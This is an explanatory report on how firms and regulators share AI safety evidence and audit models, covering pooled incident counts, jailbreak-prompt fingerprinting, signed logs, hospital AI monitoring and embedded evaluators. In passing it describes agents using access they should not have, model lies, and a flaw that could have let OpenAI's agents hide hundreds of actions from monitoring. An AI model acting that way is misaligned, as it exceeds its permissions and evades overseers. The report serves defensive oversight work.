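In conventional software security, whoever finds a flaw often tells the manufacturer first and publishes the details once a fix is available. This works less well for AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, points out that when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue. The risky behaviour may also not recur in the same way. An information exchange that waited for a complete fix might never share the finding with other firms.

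Firms can instead send different parts of the report to different recipients. Developers of affected models would receive the working attack immediately, through a secure channel and with a named person responsible for it. The wider group would get a description of the weakness, a way to detect attempts to exploit it, and any setting that reduces the risk. This is often enough for a deployer to protect itself, for example by blocking a software tool until the developer has responded.

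Someone still has to decide which developers count as affected. If the members of a small exchange make that decision alone, they can exclude a competitor and give safety as the reason. An independent coordinator could test the attack on other companies' models and notify the companies whose models are vulnerable, without revealing the details to the rest. The coordinator would need technical staff and secure facilities, and the members would have to trust it with their most dangerous findings.

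## Combining evidence without pooling raw data

Firms that are legally free to share safety information can often answer a joint question without showing one another any prompts or customer records. They can find out whether failures have become more common across the market by sharing only numbers. To search for other targets of the same attack, they need some way to compare prompts or accounts. Normally, only an investigator reconstructing a particular event has to read the logs.

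The table lists four methods, starting with the one that reveals least.

| Method | What leaves the organisation | What others can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | A number for each type of event and period | Whether a rate has changed | Useless without common definitions |
| Fingerprints | A code for each detected attack, with random errors added | Whether they have received similar prompts | Recipients can test guesses about the prompt |
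| Private set intersection | Encrypted identifiers, such as account numbers | Which identifiers are on both lists | Finds only exact matches |
| Signed log segments | The records of one interaction | Who did what, and in what order | The signer may have left something out |

Organisations can start with monthly counts and move to a more revealing method only when a count justifies it. The order of methods from least to most revealing is approximate, because a fingerprint with few errors may reveal more than a match on an account number.

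### Counts

To combine counts, the organisations agree on what to count and for how long. Each then counts its own events, and a coordinator adds up the results and compares the total with an alarm level they chose in advance. If the level is too low, they waste time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they miss real changes.

Suppose five firms each see an average of two unauthorised payments by AI agents per month. If these events happen independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, where λ is the average. Now suppose the true rate doubles to four per month at every firm.

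A firm on its own might raise an alarm at six or more events, which would give false alarms in 1.7% of normal months but detect the doubling in only 21.5% of months. If the firms add up their counts, the average rises from the normal 10 to 20. An alarm at 18 or more events then detects the change in 70.3% of months, with false alarms in 1.4% of normal months. The average wait for an alarm after the change falls from 4.7 months to 1.4.

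Pooling helps because random variation grows more slowly than the total. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average. The increase of 2 events at one firm is 1.4 standard deviations, while the combined increase of 10 across all five firms is 3.2.

The firms could also keep their counts private and tell each other only when their own alarms go off. At least one of the five would detect the doubling in 70.2% of months, almost as often as the pooled count would. But at least one would have a false alarm in 8.0% of normal months, or about once a year, compared with once every six years for the pooled count. In this example, pooling mainly reduces false alarms.

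The firms should still keep their individual alarms. If the rate doubles at only one firm, the pooled average rises from 10 to 12, and the pooled alarm goes off in 6.3% of months. The affected firm's own alarm would go off more often.

#### How the total goes wrong

Double counting is likely when several companies handle the same transaction. In the insurance example, an unauthorised payment would appear in both the software vendor's records and the insurer's. If one event in five appears in two organisations' reports, the normal total averages 12 instead of 10, and the share of months with a false alarm rises from 1.4% to 9.1%. The parties can avoid this by making one role responsible for each type of count, or by attaching a random reference number to each event so that the coordinator can remove duplicates.

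Different definitions can do more damage. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" when agents from different organisations attach different meanings to the same word, such as "authorised". People who fill in monthly returns can also interpret terms differently. If one of the five firms starts to include near misses and its normal count rises from 2 to 8, the normal total becomes 16. The pooled alarm would then go off in 34% of months in which nothing had got worse. Narrow definitions can hide a real increase. If two firms leave out half their events because nobody has confirmed any harm, the total after a real doubling is only 16, and the chance of detecting it falls from 70% to 34%.

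Correlated events are harder to handle, because the firms may all define and count them correctly. Many products use the same few models, so one faulty update can cause failures at several companies at once. In an extreme case, two shared faults occur per month on average, and each causes exactly one event at every firm. Each firm's own records look the same as before, but the total rises in steps of five and passes the alarm level whenever there are four or more faults, which happens in 14.3% of normal months.

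The firms could bring false alarms back to 1.7% by waiting for six faults, or 30 events. They would then detect a doubling in only 21.5% of months, as often as one firm alone, because five firms with identical experiences have no more statistical evidence than one. Real cases are usually less extreme, so the coordinator should set the alarm level from past totals instead of the Poisson formula. If those totals vary much more than the formula predicts, the events are probably correlated. Recording the model version beside each event would help show why.

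#### Hiding each firm's count

A firm may not want competitors to know even its monthly count of events. It can hide the count by splitting it between two coordinators. A firm with 3 events might draw 812 at random, send that number to one coordinator and send −809 to the other. Each coordinator adds up the numbers it receives from all the firms, and the two sums add up to the true total. Neither coordinator can work out any firm's count unless the two cooperate. Practical versions use a fixed range of numbers that wraps round at the end, so that the size of the number a coordinator receives reveals nothing about the firm's count.

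This protects only the individual counts. If just two firms take part, each can subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. The coordinators also can't check whether a firm has reported honestly, because they never see its count.

### Fingerprints of detected attacks

A count can show that attacks have become more frequent but not whether several firms have received the same one. People can spread misuse across several services so that no single provider sees all of it. Comparing ordinary hashes would miss any reworded version of an attack.

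Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a method developed at Microsoft that gives similar codes to prompts with similar meanings. When a service detects a suspicious prompt, it makes a fingerprint in five steps:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with general placeholders.
2. It uses an embedding model to turn the text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings produce similar lists.
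3. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random.
5. It sends the result to the other services, along with details that it does not consider private, such as the region and the software tools involved.

The other services fingerprint their own logged prompts in the same way. They compare two fingerprints by their Hamming distance, the number of positions where the bits differ. If the distance is below a set limit, the prompts count as a match. Each service investigates its own matches and reports only how many it found.

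A privacy setting, α, determines how much noise the service adds. The service keeps each bit with probability e^α/(e^α + 1) and flips it otherwise. At α = 2, the setting in the main tests, it flips about 12% of the bits, or about 92 in a 768-bit fingerprint. Two unrelated random fingerprints differ in about 384 positions, so similar prompts remain recognisable despite the noise.

#### How accurate the matches are

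Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o reword real jailbreak prompts from a published collection, either by replacing between one and 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. They then tested whether BinaryShield could tell pairs made up of an original and its reworded version from an equal number of pairs of unrelated, harmless prompts. They compared it with SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that depends more on wording than on meaning.

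Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the method finds, and has a maximum of 1. BinaryShield and SimHash both scored almost perfectly when up to ten words changed. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

In a second test, which was closer to a real search, the team hid the attack prompts in a log of 100,000 entries, most of them harmless conversations between real users and a chatbot. BinaryShield ranked the correct prompt first in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for the original, unprotected lists of numbers. The loss is small for an analyst who can look through five results, since the correct prompt was among the first five in 92.9% of searches, compared with 96.5% without protection.

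Stronger privacy makes searches much less accurate. In a log of 50,000 entries, the correct prompt came first in 44.1% of searches at α = 1 and in none at α = 0.1, the stronger privacy setting.

These results don't show how many false matches a service would get in practice. BinaryShield's scores on paraphrases imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. If an attack's fingerprint matched harmless prompts at the same rate, it would produce around 8,000 false matches in a log of 100,000. The larger test avoided this problem by ranking the entries, but every attack in it had a counterpart to find. A service that had never received the attack would still get a top-ranked result. Before the services rely on reported match counts, they should test a stricter limit on ordinary traffic and measure how many real attacks it misses.

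#### What the privacy claim covers

The random errors in BinaryShield provide a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about the data behind it. At α = 2, any single published bit is at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely under one original value as under the other, so nobody can be sure what the original value was.

However, this limit applies to each bit separately, and a fingerprint has hundreds of them. The ratios multiply, so for two prompts whose fingerprints differ in 100 bits before the noise is added, the limit is e²⁰⁰, which gives no meaningful protection to the prompt as a whole. A recipient that suspects what a prompt contained can fingerprint its guess and check whether the two fingerprints are close. BinaryShield finds paraphrases in the same way, so reducing this risk also makes it worse at matching paraphrases.

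Gill and colleagues argue that the noise makes it practically impossible to reconstruct a prompt, but they did not test any reconstruction attacks. They acknowledge that the first step can miss personal details. All their prompts were in English, and the reworded versions were synthetic. They could not test the extra details about regions and tools because no public data exists. They do not recommend a value for α and leave the choice to each organisation's privacy staff.

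BinaryShield is designed for separate services within one organisation, such as a company's consumer chatbot and its business assistant. The BinaryShield paper also describes a cloud provider that compares attacks on two of its customers. In both cases, it assumes that the attacker is an outsider who never sees the fingerprints. A competitor would receive the fingerprints and might have a commercial reason to decode them. Competing firms would therefore need to commission tests of whether prompts can be reconstructed from the fingerprints before using the method with each other. They would also have to use the same embedding model, since fingerprints from different models are not comparable.

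### Private set intersection

To find out whether the same account, payment card or network address appears in their records, firms need to match identifiers exactly. If they exchanged ordinary hashes of these identifiers, the recipients could work out the originals by guessing. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

One common version works because two secret exponents give the same result in either order. Firms A and B first agree on a large prime number *p* and a method for turning each identifier into a number *h*. They then take these steps:

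1. A chooses a secret exponent *a*, and B chooses a secret exponent *b*.
2. For each of its identifiers, A calculates *h*^*a*, divides by *p* and sends the remainder to B. B does the same with *b* and sends its results to A.
3. B raises A's numbers to the power *b*, takes the remainders again and returns them in the same order. A does the same to B's numbers with *a*, but keeps the results.
4. A compares the two lists. An identifier that both firms hold produces the same number on each.

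For example, if *p* = 23, *h* = 3, *a* = 5 and *b* = 7, A sends 13, the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 23, and B sends 2, the remainder of 3⁷. B then raises 13 to the power 7, and A raises 2 to the power 5. Both results leave a remainder of 9, so A knows that they started with the same *h*. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, or an equivalent method based on curves, so that nobody can work out the secret exponents. An outsider who intercepts the messages cannot test a list of guesses without one of those exponents.

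If B shuffles A's numbers before returning them, A learns only how many identifiers match, which is enough to decide whether a joint investigation is worthwhile. The firms can then ask their lawyers for permission to identify the matching accounts.

The method does not stop a firm from adding entries that don't belong on its list. A could add the email addresses of people it would like as customers and find out which of them already use B's service. To prevent this, the firms can limit the size of each list, allow only identifiers connected to a recorded incident, and have an outsider check a sample. They also need to investigate every match before blocking anyone, because hundreds of people at a university or an office may share one network address.

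Private set intersection also fails if an attacker uses a new account for each service. BinaryShield might still recognise a reworded prompt, but it could not show that the same person sent both versions.

### Signed log segments

A match can lead two firms to the same incident, but it will not explain how the incident unfolded. For this they have to disclose some of their records. The common identity system and signed logs that Reid and colleagues propose for this purpose belong to a "federated audit infrastructure" with three parts:

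- **Separate logs.** Each organisation records what its own agents do and keeps the records in its own systems.
- **A shared identity layer.** Every agent has an identifier that links it to a responsible person or organisation, and other participants can check this link.
- **Participant signatures.** Each organisation signs its part of the record, so that others can tell if anyone changes it afterwards.

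The identifiers should distinguish between running copies of the same agent. Otherwise, an investigator may know which product made a payment but not which of 50 copies did it. Organisations should also avoid letting several agents share one service account, because the log would then contain only the account's name.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent, its manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

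Neither company's log is sufficient to explain this. The seller can show that an agent accepted its offer, and the buyer can show that the limit had changed. With the audit infrastructure in place, an investigator could use the following procedure:

1. Look up the agents' identifiers to find the two companies responsible.
2. Ask each company for the signed records of this transaction only.
3. Check the signatures.
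4. Put the entries in order, using the transaction number and the recorded times.

The combined record would show when the limit changed, when the agent last checked it, and when the agent made the commitment. In the example, the marketplace's dispute process, not the record, would determine which company has to bear the loss.

#### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, so the company can't submit a different version later without others noticing.

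A signature commits the signer to a statement but, as Reid and colleagues point out, does not prove that the recorded action took place. The signature will still be valid if the buyer's software records "limit checked" without performing the check, if the system clock is wrong, or if someone has stolen the key.

A signature also does not show that the record is complete. Companies can make later deletions detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one and regularly sending the latest hash to a shared log. Removing an old entry would then break the chain. This does not reveal actions that a company never recorded. If the missing action was a message or payment between two companies, the other company's log may reveal the gap, but a company's internal steps have no second record. In the purchasing example, only the buyer's log shows when the manager changed the limit.

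Even accurate and complete logs may not identify who was at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the decisive step is hard to recognise from those where no such step exists, because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Participants should therefore agree in advance how to divide responsibility when the logs don't settle it. Logs also show what an agent did but not necessarily why, so an auditor may need access to the model to explain its behaviour.

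The infrastructure is still largely a proposal. Reid and colleagues believe the individual technologies are available, but note that different vendors' identity systems may not work together and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Companies that want to start now could choose one type of transaction, agree on a common reference number for it, and practise reconstructing a harmless test case from both logs.

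### FAMOS in hospitals

Newton's Tree, a British health technology company, has built the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), which compares the performance of AI products across hospitals. FAMOS collects summary figures and leaves patient records at the hospital. The company piloted it at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, with chest X-ray software from Qure.ai and Annalise. The pilot was part of the AI Airlock, a test programme run by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

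The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes three measures on the FAMOS dashboard: changes in image quality, changes in the AI's results, and how often staff agree with the AI. A sudden rise in agreement may be a sign of automation bias, in which people accept a computer's answer without checking it properly.

Access depends on the organisation's role. A hospital can see figures for every AI product it uses and can look into individual cases. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own products across all hospitals. Regulators see combined trends for all products and hospitals, but not individual records.

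Newton's Tree also has an overview of all products and sites, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025). Federation therefore keeps patient records at the hospitals but gives one supplier an unusually broad view of performance. Workshop participants noted that such dashboards could eventually become critical infrastructure. Hospitals that depend on one should make sure that their contracts restrict how the supplier uses the data and that they can obtain their own figures if the supplier closes.

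#### Results and claims

The MHRA report contains only interim results. X-rays appeared on the dashboard soon after they were processed. Glasgow had twice as many images with artefacts, such as jewellery, and its data fell into four groups, probably because the images came from four hospitals. These findings are useful for anyone combining data, because the same software was working under different conditions at each site.

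The result on human behaviour is less certain. Four people read X-rays at each site, and their agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but remained fairly stable in Leeds. All four readers in Glasgow were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. The MHRA considers automation bias a possible explanation, but warns that a single reader could have caused much of the change.

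Agreement also does not show who was right. If the AI was accurate, the trainees in Glasgow may have been learning from it. To find out, the hospital could ask experienced radiologists to read a sample of the same X-rays without seeing the AI's answers. FAMOS could help choose the sample, but it can't replace this check.

Another part of the same MHRA report states that the pilot identified over-reliance at one hospital site, and the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) presents over-reliance as a pattern that the monitoring could detect. The interim results support a weaker conclusion, that the dashboard showed a change worth investigating.

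Haris Shuaib, chief executive of the supplier, Newton's Tree, writes in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that figures appeared within 20 seconds of the AI's output. He also writes that hospitals can compare performance without moving patient data offsite, and that static reports would not have produced the same insights. He gives no results from a comparison with static reports. *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance tools, presents the service as a way to keep safe products safe. The pilot did not measure whether the service prevented harm to patients. The MHRA describes the study as retrospective, so it is weak evidence for how staff would respond to live warnings.

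#### From a warning to a decision

Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that combined figures can hide changes in small groups of patients, partly because FAMOS does not include demographic data. If an AI system normally marks 20% of X-rays as abnormal, but the rate falls to 10% for a group that makes up one patient in twenty, the overall rate would fall only to 19.5%. A hospital would need to count this group separately to notice the problem, but the rate in a smaller group would vary more by chance, and individual patients might be easier to identify.

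The pilot also did not settle when a change should trigger an alarm. One suggestion at the workshop was to investigate any deviation of 5% from an agreed standard, and another was to use a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. Participants generally favoured local thresholds, which makes sense given the differences between Leeds and Glasgow. But a manufacturer that combines alarms from several hospitals has to know how each hospital set its threshold, or it may mistake the effect of a lower threshold for worse product performance.

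An alarm does not prove that the AI made an error, so someone has to examine the cases behind it. The hospital has the images and the clinical staff, while the manufacturer knows the software. At the workshop, manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage enough once a product was in use. A contract for a service like FAMOS should therefore name a person at each organisation to respond to alarms and give them a deadline and the authority to suspend the product.

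## Auditing a general-purpose model across several auditors and deployments

The hospitals in the FAMOS pilot could see how an AI product performed on their own X-rays, but not how the manufacturer had built or tested it. A third-party audit can examine both. Audits of general-purpose models are harder to organise because a developer may run many versions of a model at once, and other firms build the model into products that the developer never sees. Several auditors therefore have to divide the work and combine their results.

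### The audit procedure

The parties can organise an audit in seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the auditors will check, with the exact model version and settings it applies to.
2. Divide the work between the model, the developer's practices and the applications built on the model.
3. Agree what each auditor may see and who settles disputes about access.
4. Run the tests, and record any planned test that the auditors could not run.
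5. Compare the findings and investigate contradictions.
6. Publish the conclusions together with their limits.
7. List the changes that would make each conclusion out of date and require new tests.

In the insurance example, auditors need a specific statement to test, such as that the assistant, with the March version of the model and its current instructions, refuses fewer than 2% of valid water-damage claims. They could not test a general statement that it is "safe". One auditor might test how the model reads policy wording, another could check whether the developer follows its own release procedure, and a third could recheck refusals at several insurers. A lead auditor should be responsible for the overall conclusion, because otherwise each auditor could assume that someone else had tested the vendor's software. The audit also checks whether the parties carry out the monitoring duties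 they have divided among themselves.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a plan for auditing the developers of the most capable models. They warn against abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four:

- An auditor tests the best-known product and misses a riskier internal model or a version made for one customer.
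- The developer changes the filters, instructions or software tools around a model after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The public product is secure, but an attacker can steal the model's weights from a poorly protected training system.

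To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained computing use could reveal a model the developer has not disclosed.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The prices below are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

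| Level | Length and price | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
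| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Possibly late 2027 |

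At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from it. The column on what auditors could miss is still useful whoever does the auditing, because customers can use it to see how little an inexpensive audit can establish.

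Deeper access requires more protection for the developer's secrets. Auditors can provide it by working on the developer's premises, using its computers and signing confidentiality agreements. The test environment should prevent the developer from watching the tests, since a developer that saw them could train a model to pass. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

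### How much access an auditor needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's access to the model, amount of data and size, and ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
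|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's task | Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Detect whether a developer has replaced the classifier's answer with its answer to a different input | Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
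| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access reduced the fairness audit's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. The small effect of access is plausible because a fairness gap is a difference between outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

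Detecting manipulation required access to more than the classifier's final prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, however much data or computing capacity they had. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output, which holds some of the model's intermediate calculations, added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. After about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

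For lie detection, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data could make up for only part of the gain from a hidden layer. On average, probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

The lie detectors worked much less well on types of lie that weren't used in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type used in training to 0.67 on other types. An auditor who tests a detector only on the type of lie used to train it could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

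These results are too narrow to set a legal minimum for access. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the lies used in training came from models that had been told to deceive. Many of the charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look more accurate than they typically were. Other methods might also achieve more with the same access, and the experiments did not cover interviews, internal documents or training data. The results still support deciding on access separately for each claim. An auditor checking whether the insurance assistant treats two groups differently may need many queries and no access to internals, while one who suspects that the developer is supplying false answers needs to see inside the model.

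### When local audits do not add up

Separate audits may miss a larger pattern even if every auditor has enough access and reaches the right conclusion. Suppose two lenders use products built on the same model, and auditors compare approval rates for groups A and B at each lender.

| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 | Both lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved / applied | 720 / 900 (80%) | 20 / 100 (20%) | 740 / 1,000 (74%) |
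| Group B: approved / applied | 68 / 100 (68%) | 153 / 900 (17%) | 221 / 1,000 (22.1%) |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

If the auditors accept any ratio above 0.8, both lenders pass. But across the two lenders, group B's approval rate is less than a third of group A's, because most of group A applies to the lender that approves more people. If each group had split evenly between the lenders, the combined rates would have been 50% for group A and 42.5% for group B, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.85.

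The combined ratio shows that the groups have very different outcomes but does not explain why. Lender 2 may offer riskier loans, or its applicants may have lower incomes. Group B may live nearer lender 2's branches. Lender 1 may advertise mainly to group A, or a broker may send group B applicants to lender 2 even when they qualify for better terms. An investigator would have to compare applicants with similar finances and find out how they reached each lender. Even the ratio of 0.85 at each lender would need an explanation, since a passing score does not rule out discrimination.

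Only a party with figures from both lenders can see the combined pattern. The lenders could share counts of applications and approvals by group without exchanging anyone's file. They would need to account for people who applied to both, and they might not have reliable information about group membership.

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of Santander's AI laboratory found a related problem within a single simulated institution. They modelled 200 credit components that assess applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. Each component lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty, and estimates are less certain for one group because its members have thin credit files. The local check tests only whether a component treats applicants with the same adjusted score alike.

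Every component passed this check throughout. However, a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans made the components steadily more cautious, and the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05, the chosen limit, to 0.41. When the simulation monitored the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components, it stayed at about 0.052.

The mechanism differs from the one in the lender example, where the gap comes from how applicants divide between two firms. The simulation partly builds in its result by making the components more cautious at almost every step. The corrective rule also has immediate access to the exact gap, which a real bank could not have. The experiment therefore shows that local checks can miss a growing disparity, but it does not estimate how often this happens at banks. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as a conceptual demonstration.

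### Conflicting findings

Auditors who disagree should first check whether they used the same model version, safety filters and definition of a failure. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of financial auditing, so such differences are likely.

Some contradictions between auditors' findings are due to chance. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of a certain type of request, and two auditors each send it 300 requests. Each auditor has a 22% chance of seeing no failures and a 44% chance of seeing two or more. If one finds none and the other finds two, they should combine their results or run more tests before deciding that one of them made a mistake.

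The lead auditor shouldn't settle a disagreement by averaging conclusions. If an auditor with access to training records finds that the developer skipped a release test, a clean result from an auditor who only queried the model does not contradict that finding, because the second auditor could not have seen that the test was skipped. If two auditors with similar access still disagree after repeating each other's work, the report should include both conclusions and explain what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

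### Publication, repeat audits and use by several regulators

Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The public might receive a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The redacted version should state how much the company removed and whether the missing material affects any conclusion.

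Each finding also needs its own conditions for being rechecked, because parts of the system change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model release, a training run or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring should cover settings that can change at any time. For the insurers, a finding about the refusal rate would lapse when the developer replaced the model, but a finding about the developer's release procedure could remain valid.

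Several regulators could use the same audit if it keeps facts separate from legal conclusions. For example, an auditor could establish that an agent entered an outside computer system, when it did so and which safeguards failed. A Californian authority and the EU's AI Office could then each decide whether the event was reportable under its own law. The developer would go through one technical examination instead of two. However, both regulators need to know who paid for the audit, see the full evidence and be able to question the auditor.

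Shared audits also spread mistakes. If three regulators rely on one faulty test, all three may reach the wrong conclusion. They can reduce this risk by having a different auditor repeat a small sample of the tests. Whether a regulator should accept findings from an authority in another country is a separate legal question.

### Choosing and paying auditors

A developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may avoid harsh conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, standardising contract terms and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose a nonprofit body that would supervise auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw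 their accreditation.

The alternatives to having developers pay auditors also have weaknesses. Donations may run out, and donors have their own priorities. A fund that all developers pay into would weaken the link between an auditor and any one company, but somebody would still have to select the auditors. A regulator could do this if it had enough technical knowledge to judge them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that most evaluators were nonprofits and that nobody had settled how to fund the larger role that companies and the US government wanted them to play.

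Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows how conflicts of interest can arise. In September 2026 it selected Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). This doesn't prove that Faculty will be lenient, but Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's success. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

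### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for an extended period. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to give them access similar to an employee's and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the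 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Negotiations over publication were difficult after the pledges. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. The October reports on the summer pilot show that this had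 not applied in the pilot.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors. The table draws on trade-press coverage, critics' accounts and Apollo Research's own description.

| Assessor | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the developer's control, and whether existing safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
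| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest training run of one type | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive model versions, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on their task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers can't judge a finding of no problems unless they know what the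 assessors could not examine.

The pilot still falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from the announcements themselves. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,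 the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but also concludes that it does not provide employee-level access.

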